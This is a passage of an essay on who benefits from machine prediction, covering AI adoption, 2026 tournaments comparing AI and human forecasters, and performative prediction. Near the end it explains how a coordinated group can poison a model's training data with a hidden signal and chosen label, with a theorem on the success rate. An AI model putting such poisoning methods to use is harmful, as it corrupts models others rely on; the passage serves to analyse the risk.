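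The city then hired a large engineering company, AECOM, to run the programme, and the new managers stopped using the predictions. Crews dug block by block across the whole city, which was easier to defend to residents who wondered why a neighbour had come first. In 2018 they found pipes to replace at only about 15% of the homes where they dug. The rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because crews had already dealt with many of the likeliest houses. The researchers still had the better forecast, but the city decided where to dig. In 2019 a revised legal settlement required the city to use the model again.

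Flint's researchers had a forecasting model but lacked the power to act on its forecasts. Those who have such power can often manage with much worse forecasts. A government has police, courts and tax records, and a company that controls a chokepoint can profit from a fairly crude guess about who will need it. So if the benefits of prediction go to those who can act on it, power could become more concentrated among people who already have a lot of it.

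### Adoption through a whole economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that historians and governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. He thinks the main benefits of general-purpose technologies, which are useful in most of the economy, come decades later and go to the country that spreads them most widely. He therefore rejects, for these technologies, the usual account that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

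In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of new machine-making methods through many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States kept its overall lead by using computers more widely.

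Wide use of prediction could likewise matter more than having the best model. Suppose one country's excellent model raises output by 5% in a tenth of its economy, and another's ordinary model raises it by 3% in half of its economy. The first country's total output rises by 0.5% and the second's by 1.5%. But Ding's cases concern growth over decades, and a financial panic or an invasion may be over in weeks, so his theory is a better guide to long-term national wealth than to who will win a crisis.

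Organisations can be slow to make use of a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that the gains from electricity did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners saved little by installing electric motors in old buildings. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

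Machine prediction has spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning that predict what individuals will do in order to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal sentencing and insurance. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex tools have sometimes failed badly. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

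General use of AI has grown faster, but early figures exaggerated its importance. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults misses much of the heaviest business use. It also argues that search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, are better comparisons than the personal computer. Both objections are reasonable, and the 2024 figures are a weak guide because the technology has changed so much since.

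A stronger reply is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. Software engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand. A capable enough model could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, test the result and teach the staff to use it. Adoption would then speed up as models improved, and the country with the best model might also adopt AI fastest. Some delays would remain, because a regulator may insist on a trial, and a trial of a sepsis tool has to wait for patients to develop sepsis.

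How quickly we should expect change depends on how capable AI becomes. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widely held view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that both sides named in its title expect AI to behave mostly as a normal tool until it reaches something like strong artificial general intelligence.

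Ding's view would look doubtful if the country with the best models kept gaining ground on countries that used AI more widely. His view would also matter less if countries everywhere began using new models routinely within weeks of release instead of years, because countries would differ mainly in the quality of their models.

### Good enough and in use

Armed forces face the same problem with less time to solve it. The officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor, and Danzig made the same point with his comparison to a guest whose jaw is wired. Another expert told them that leaders lack "visceral belief" in AI more than they lack information about it. Hardware can also be slow to mobilise, so Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would take to turn its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with many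 scattered data centres might be less ready than a rival with fewer.

Goldman and Grossman (2026) turn this into a doctrine in *From Data to Victory*. Emily Goldman is a strategist at the US National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago. They want armed forces to pursue "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models and using them while stopping an enemy from doing the same. They prefer an adequate model that is already in use in the field to a superb one that is still in a laboratory.

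British controllers in the Second World War used a simple predictive rule, the Tizzy angle, to set fighters on a course to meet incoming bombers. It raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. The rule was useful because Britain had the radar stations, telephone lines and commanders to turn its answer into orders within minutes.

The war in Ukraine shows how a side with a better model can lose its advantage. In 2024 Ukraine used AI to get round Russian jamming of the radio links to its drones. A pilot picks out a target, such as a tank, before the drone enters the jammed area. A model on board then estimates where the tank is in each new video frame and steers towards it. In 2025, according to Goldman and Grossman, Russia regained the advantage without a predictive model, by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which an enemy can't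 jam.

Goldman and Grossman count the cables as better "analytic infrastructure", and so as a win for analytic superiority. That makes the idea hard to test, because if data, models, cables, training and strategy all count, almost any victory can be taken as confirmation afterwards. The narrower claim, that a usable model beats a better one nobody has deployed, is sound but close to a truism. The outcome depends on how long the better model stays in the laboratory.

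Sometimes the best modeller is also the best at using models. Goldman and Grossman describe how Google built a new system for storing and analysing huge amounts of data in the early 2000s, and used it to improve search, news and translation. Competitors got comparable tools only when an open-source version called Hadoop appeared, and by then Google had moved on to the next generation. AI developers could get a similar head start in forecasting, because they can use a model internally before they release it. Alexander reports that one reviewer suspects AI companies already take strategic advice from unreleased models, though the reviewer had little inside information.

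Using a model well also can't always make up for its being weaker. In the example of the two supply roads, South could train every officer to use its planning system and still lose its army, because the system looked only three steps ahead and the trap closed at the fourth. If AI's abilities rise in jumps like that, a model that was adequate may become inadequate without warning. But a force using open-weight models, which trail the frontier, could make up much of the difference by using them well if abilities rise smoothly.

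Militaries could use the war games they already run to help distinguish between these possibilities. One team would get the stronger model but little time to practise, and the other would get a weaker model it had used for months. If the first team usually won, Goldman and Grossman's advice would look much worse.

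## How well AI now forecasts social and political events

Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and skilled people most directly test the view that there is a low ceiling on how well anyone can predict these events. By the end of 2026, the AI systems and the people were about equally accurate. That could mean that both had reached the ceiling, or that the AI systems were about to overtake the people.

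### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are frontier models running inside a program called a scaffold, which guides their research. The scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and may start extra copies of a model, called subagents, that each investigate one part. It then prompts the model for a probability, usually several times, and combines the answers.

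For the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a forecasting system built by the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its rationale was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness, and that the country doesn't count colds well enough to show a halving. A system from another startup, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, though all three forecasts could share the same error.

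Cassi AI's system led the ForecastBench ranking in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it retrieves recent material and filters out anything stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Metaculus runs much simpler bots, which search the internet, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the results. The prompt includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots came second out of 96 in a tournament in mid-2025, but the best of them came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The software built around the model therefore seems to matter more now than it did.

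The last stage is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. If a model's 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, its operator can lower them before submitting them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, calibrate the result and cap it to avoid getting too close to 0% or 100%.

An AI forecaster's great advantage over a person is the amount of work it can do. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville thinks machines still have worse judgement than people, but has come to believe judgement matters less in forecasting than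 it seemed to. People often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long.

### Testing without hindsight

A model trained on text from 2025 may answer questions about that year's events from its training data instead of forecasting them. Developers can test an older model on events after its training ended, but its web searches may still turn up pages that reveal the answer. Asking about events that haven't happened yet is safer. The benchmark ForecastBench does this, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that it removes the risk of contaminated training data.

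Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and the other half come from prediction platforms. The benchmark reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. On this scale, a forecaster who is always certain and always right would score 100, and one who answers 50% to everything would score 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

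In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters had three days to answer each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used each team's median forecast.

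If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probability each team gave to that outcome. Suppose the bots say the event has a 1% chance of happening and the professionals say 10%. The bots gain about 10 points if it doesn't happen and lose 230 if it does. They would need about 24 such gains to make up for one such loss, which explains why bot makers cap their forecasts.

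### The results of 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described an earlier update in which superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model tested, GPT-4.5. In the July results, the p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. By October, according to Harford, the best AI systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

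The professionals' lead over the bots in FutureEval almost disappeared in the year to summer 2026. The right-hand column of the table expresses each lead as the probability that the professionals would have given, on average, to an outcome that occurred and that the bots had put at 50%.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Professionals' forecast where bots said 50% |
|---|---|---|
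| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 56% |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 60% |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 51% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 50% |

In the April–June 2025 season, Metaculus put the chance of a lead as large as the professionals had over the bots, if the two teams were equally good, at about one in 100,000. For summer 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so the remaining lead could easily be luck. Individually, the professionals were still a little stronger. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots didn't help.

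AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season on subjects such as elections in Nepal and a possible American attack on Iran. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer tournament still running, a bot called Laertes led with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that summer at only 15%. In November Alexander cited the Cup as a contest in which AI now equals or beats the best people. But with only about fifty questions a season, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Only four of the top ten in spring, two humans and two bots, were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

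### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

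Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom revised their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The objection is serious for the ForecastBench result, because Good Judgment's research found that teams beat individuals. It applies less to FutureEval, where the professionals could talk to one another and still only matched the bots. Hatch replies that Metaculus professionals aren't Superforecasters, a title that Good Judgment has trademarked and awards only after at least 100 questions. Nobody has yet tested AI against Good Judgment's own teams on the same questions, and Hatch says that the leading AI companies haven't accepted an invitation to do so.

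A third complaint is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting the price shown would score 70.9 on the market questions. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than that. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than guessing, and 68.1 with it.

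The top forecasters, however, seem to have added something of their own rather than just copying the market price. On market questions, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6. Even an up-to-date price from the day the forecast was due would have scored only 72.3. The two leads over the market are similar in size, but neither is statistically significant after Dominus's correction for running 527 tests.

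The *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with the market's. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The test covers few events, since the Fed meets about eight times a year, but it suggests how an AI that relies on market prices could repeat the market's mistakes.

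### How much room is left

If people and machines forecast about equally well because both have reached a limit, more computing power will improve accuracy only slightly. The 2010 study by Goel, Reeves, Watts and Pennock suggests such a limit, since its prediction markets barely beat simple models. Its film model used little more than the number of screens a film would open on and how often people searched for it online, yet markets improved on it by only 6%. Alexander had an AI repeat the sports analysis with recent bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, two far larger markets. The AI found almost the same small margin, though Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

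The most striking evidence of a limit to prediction concerns individual lives. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

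This result suggests that a large file on each citizen may not reveal the citizen's future, but it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty was irreducible. The surveys may have missed what mattered, such as a teacher who took an interest in the child, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning the effects of 13,000 variables. Even if one family's eviction is hard to predict, the national eviction rate may not be, because individual surprises tend to cancel out in a large population.

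Alexander is more optimistic in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, with estimates of 54% to 62% where a market of skilled humans gives 50%. But two of the three estimates depend heavily on the score of one human team, Samotsvety, on a scale where ordinary professionals score about 35. Samotsvety's own published record implies a score of 50, but a reviewer suggested 40 was more realistic.

The ceiling for AI depends heavily on whether Samotsvety scores 50 or 40. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals, the ceiling is 65 with Samotsvety at 50, but only 45 with Samotsvety at 40, which is barely above the best people. The chess estimate adds roughly three such gaps, because top players now need a handicap of two or three pawns against the best programs, about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster. That gives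 a ceiling of 95 with Samotsvety at 50 or 55 with Samotsvety at 40, compared with Alexander's figure of 85.

Chess is also a questionable guide because it involves no chance. A player who loses could always, in principle, have found better moves, while a forecaster who was wrong about an election may have had no way to do better. None of the three comparisons measures the limit.

Markets priced at 50% also give a better forecaster the most room to improve. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a market puts an event at 2% and the true probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 3% will get almost the same accuracy score as the market. The AI's average improvement over all questions would therefore be smaller than its improvement at 50% suggests.

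Still, it seems possible to forecast more accurately than current market prices do. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have been settled, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, about a sixth lower (better) than the market's 0.100. That is a small sample, and one of the platforms, Manifold, uses play money. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A better forecaster could correct those biases, so there is probably some room for improvement in those areas.

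### Where AI forecasts are weak

Tournament questions tend to be short-term and precise. FutureEval's spring questions, for instance, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April. Good Judgment thinks many of ForecastBench's market questions are no closer to what decision-makers need to know. Its example is whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Many superforecasters said in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that AI excels where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse and depend on context.

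AI has done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, and the systems didn't seem to fully understand what a condition meant. Its researchers told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement, but that AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess whether it is better than an average smart person.

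A user can catch some of these mistakes without waiting for the outcome. In the earlier example, the risk of recession was 50% if the opposition won and 20% if it lost, so the overall risk must lie between those figures. If a separate forecast put the overall risk at 60%, at least one of the three numbers would be wrong. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, however, and may reflect correlation rather than cause. At least one company tries to build causal forecasts out of conditional ones, but Alexander knows of no study of how well that works.

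Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. Bad luck is unlikely to explain errors in the same direction every year. A government that relied on such forecasts might be slow to notice a rival's breakthrough.

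Rare shocks such as coups pose a different problem, because mistakes about them barely affect accuracy scores. Suppose a type of crisis has a 2% chance each year in each country, and a model always forecasts 1%. Its average Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster's, although it understates the risk by half. Over 100 country-years, the model's forecast implies one crisis on average and the true rate implies two, a difference that chance could easily explain. Following the advice to favour the status quo helps a bot on most questions, but it would also make the bot slow to predict a shock.

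Long-range forecasts take so long to check that nobody has much of a track record on them. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, concluded that the question was too unusual for the systems to forecast well. That may be right, but people could use the same argument to dismiss almost any forecast they disliked.

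### Parity is not superiority

The results of 2026 show that AI has caught up with human forecasters on mixed sets of fairly short-term questions. Alexander's summary in July was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. These results don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitics.

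A single FutureEval season would reveal a large AI lead but could miss a small one. The spring 2026 season had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. If the bots were as good as Alexander's highest estimate, they would gain about 12.5 points on each question that the professionals put at 50%. At the lowest estimate, they would gain about 4 points on those questions and less on ones where the answer was already fairly clear. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of that size.

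The trend so far fits either view. Bots improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then by only one more by the summer. They may have slowed because they reached the limit, but the last change could easily be due to chance.

Even if AI never forecasts better than the best people, its forecasts are far cheaper. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question like the one about colds. At $8 a question, a ministry or a company could get thousands of AI forecasts for the same price and update them whenever the news changed.

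## What happens when the people being predicted respond

People can respond to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this a self-negating forecast. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome more likely. Predictions by Zillow, an American property website, directly affect house sale prices, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). Forecasting tournaments don't capture these effects well, even when they cover elections and wars, because they mostly ask about events that their forecasts won't affect.

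### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. He and the mathematician John von Neumann later analysed an extreme case of the problem from a Sherlock Holmes story.

Holmes is on a train from London to Dover that stops at Canterbury. Moriarty, who wants to kill him, is following on a faster train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go on to Dover, he should go there too. But Holmes can foresee that and get off at Canterbury, Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* gives the payoffs that von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned to Holmes. Moriarty's are the same with the sign reversed.

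| | Moriarty goes to Dover | Moriarty stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes goes to Dover** | −100 | 50 |
| **Holmes gets off at Canterbury** | 0 | −100 |

Holmes's best plan is to choose at random, with odds that give him the same expected payoff whatever Moriarty does. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability p, his expected payoff is −100p if Moriarty goes there and 150p − 100 if Moriarty stops at Canterbury. The two are equal, at −40, when p is 0.4. A fair coin would be worse, because Moriarty could go to Dover every time and lower Holmes's expected payoff to −50. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time. The two men then meet with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London.

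If Moriarty could predict Holmes's choice perfectly, Holmes's payoff would always be −100. Randomising raises his average payoff by 60, to −40. He still loses on average because Moriarty has the faster train and a wrong guess hurts Moriarty less than it hurts Holmes. Randomising can take away an opponent's predictive edge but not the opponent's other advantages.

### Forecasts that survive publication

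Holmes wants Moriarty's prediction to be wrong, but most voters and shoppers don't care whether a forecaster is right, and respond to a forecast only if it tells them something useful. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction would still come true.

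Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections that year. Some voters may join the side the forecast puts ahead (a bandwagon effect), and others may rally to the side it puts behind (an underdog effect). Simon's argument can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the share of the vote that a forecaster might publish for a candidate, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the share the candidate would then get. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The curve of results can't start below the diagonal, because nobody gets less than 0%, or end above it, because nobody gets more than 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecaster who publishes the number at that point will be right.

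Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses 0.2 points to the underdog effect for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If a forecaster published 58%, the candidate would get 56.4%. A published forecast of 56.7% would be accurate, because the candidate would then get 56.7%.

A forecaster can publish a prediction that stays correct after voters react to it only by knowing how they will react, and such a prediction may not exist. Grunberg (1986) maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

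Jumps are also common, because people often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. For example, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is above a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example with a jump at 50%. If the published forecast is 50% or less, the event's true chance is one point higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, the true chance is one point lower. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it will be right on average.

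Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that are right on average in this way, however people respond. This largely answers Morgenstern, but the algorithm learns from repeated forecasts and outcomes, so it suits an app with millions of users much better than a finance ministry. The forecasts may also be useless. In the example, they earn a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. The most accurate forecaster there would push the outcome to one extreme. Publishing 0%, for instance, would make the true chance 1% and earn a better score of 0.01.

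### Models that fail when governments use them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to choose economic policies. These models described how people had behaved under past policies. But people base their decisions partly on policy, so a new policy can change the relationships that the models rely on.

The classic example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. Firms hire more people when prices rise faster than wages, but workers who expect the inflation will ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Keynesian economists disputed how much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s this effect explained. The Lucas critique shows that a model can fail after a policy change, but not how badly it will fail in a given case.

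An AI model that has predicted well may stop doing so once someone with power starts to rely on it. A customs service could train a model on several years of smuggling records and find that it predicts the next year's smuggling very well. If the service then moves its inspectors to the ports where the model predicts smuggling, the smugglers will move too. The service needed a forecast of the move's effects, including the smugglers' reaction, and records from before the move may not contain enough information to make one.

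### Retraining and its limits

Machine learning researchers had mostly ignored this problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave it a general form in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A forecast that nobody sees or uses changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in holding that all predictions about people are performative.

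Developers usually respond to changing behaviour by retraining the model on newer data. Suppose a union calls a series of one-day strikes, and the share of workers who join each one is 0.4 plus 0.2 times the published forecast, because workers are readier to strike if they expect company. If the first forecast is 0.4, the share who join is 0.48. If the forecaster then publishes each result as the next forecast, the shares for the following two strikes are 0.496 and 0.4992. They settle at 0.5, because a forecast of 0.5 produces a matching result (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5).

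Retraining works here because the response is weak, so each round cuts the error to a fifth. If people overreacted, and the share was 1.1 minus 1.2 times the forecast, a first forecast of 0.4 would lead to 0.62, then 0.356, then 0.673, with every result further from 0.5 than the last. For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β is how much a shift in the data can tilt that curve.

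A model that has settled looks like the best available when its owner checks it against current data, but the model helped to produce those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A police force that patrols wherever its model predicts crime will record more crime there, and may conclude that the model is accurate. Conversely, if a school's warnings help pupils to stay on, fewer of them drop out than the model predicted, and the model looks wrong even though the warnings worked.

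### From prediction to influence

A forecaster can therefore become more accurate either by learning how people behave or, as Zuboff argued, by steering them to behave more predictably. Steering improves accuracy only if people respond strongly enough. Suppose the rule from the strike example now gives the chance that a strike happens at all. Publishing 50% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. Publishing 100% would raise the chance only to 60% and worsen the score to 0.40. But if the chance were 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast, publishing 100% would raise it to 90% and improve the score to 0.10.

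Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can steer people. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what that person would do if the firm made change f, dist is the size of the difference, and the sum runs over all N users. Suppose the most effective change a video site could make would lead half its users to watch 20 more minutes of political video a day and not affect the rest. The site's performative power over political viewing would be 10 minutes per user per day.

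A firm with no performative power can learn to predict people's behaviour but cannot steer it. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and tailoring predictions to individuals increases it. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, neither has any. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, since someone who leaves a social network, for example, may lose touch with friends. Still, Morgenstern had already noticed that a lone forecaster influences events more than one with competitors.

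Google's search results show how large the effect could be. In experiments, consistently moving the top result down the page could cut its clicks by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them when it ranks first or second. They reduce the effect by a fifth because the site is sometimes second, and calculate that Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

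Some of those figures are assumptions, and the result is weak evidence about the power of prediction, because a search engine with a much worse model but just as many users could move the same link down the page. This supports Doctorow's emphasis on monopoly. Better prediction would still help Google choose which users to steer and how.

A platform is also unusually well placed to learn how people respond to its forecasts. If a model always gives the same forecast for the same data, it can be impossible to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of whatever it was based on. A platform can solve this by varying some forecasts at random, and it can run that experiment on millions of users in an afternoon. A government trying to predict the decisions of a rival's cabinet can't run such an experiment.

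### Becoming harder to predict

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The predictor wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Against an opponent who shows heads and tails equally often and at random, the predictor's average gain is zero, however good its model. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the predictor can gain an average of 0.2 a round (0.6 − 0.4) by always showing heads.

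A predictor has to detect a habit before it can exploit it. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 3% of the time, so it takes roughly 100 rounds to be fairly sure that someone who chose one of two options 60% of the time wasn't choosing at random. AI therefore most threatens people who make the same kind of choice very often, such as drivers on patrol or shops setting prices. A government that has faced a particular kind of crisis only twice has left little data for a model to learn from, so it has little need to randomise.

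Randomising has little downside only when the options are about equally good. If one supply road takes a day and another takes three, an army that uses each half the time adds a day to its average journey, even if nobody attacks. Long-term commitments, such as whether to have a navy, can't be randomised every year the way patrol routes can be varied. An elected minister who chose a policy by tossing a coin would also struggle to defend the choice if it went wrong.

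Deception is another option. In the standard theory, people change what a model sees about them as long as they gain more than they give up. Someone who would gain 500 from a loan will spend 100 on looking more creditworthy, but not 600. The lender does best to rely on signals that are expensive to fake. For the same reason, a state may have to move real troops to the wrong place to mislead a rival's model, which leaves fewer in the right one. The theory assumes that people know exactly how the model works and respond perfectly rationally, so it probably overstates how well people can fool a model whose workings are secret.

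People can also tamper with the data that a model learns from. *Out of Site* (2019) mentions a browser extension, built by Howe and Nissenbaum, that hides a user's real interests by obfuscating clicks on advertisements. A group can do more by acting together. Its members add the same hidden signal, such as an invisible watermark, to everything they upload, and attach the label they want the model to learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a theorem for how often the model will then apply that label to anything that carries the signal:

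success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's. If the group supplies 1% of the data and the signal occurs naturally once in 100,000 records, it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. If the signal occurs once in 200 records, the guarantee falls to about 50%.

A small group, such as drivers who want to raise fares on a ride-hailing app, could therefore have a large effect. But the model has to be learning from their data, the members have to coordinate, and the owner mustn't spot and remove the signal. A cabinet that rarely publishes anything can't easily poison a rival's model, though it also gives that model less to work with.

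### Private and public forecasts

Keeping a forecast private prevents people from reacting to it directly, but they can still react to what its owner does. A trader who buys on a forecast moves the price, and a codebreaker who acts on every decoded message soon reveals that the code is broken. The owner loses the advantage fastest when the other side is watching closely and has an easy alternative, and keeps most of it when the other side has none. For example, a country with a single port has nowhere else to send its ships, even if it reads a rival's forecast that the port will close.

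Whoever publishes a forecast gives up the advantage of knowing first, but can influence people who trust the forecast. That influence is hard to abuse repeatedly if mistakes are obvious. In the original strike example, a union that published a forecast of 90% would raise turnout from 50% to 58%. Everyone would see that the forecast was 32 points too high, and fewer workers would believe the next one.

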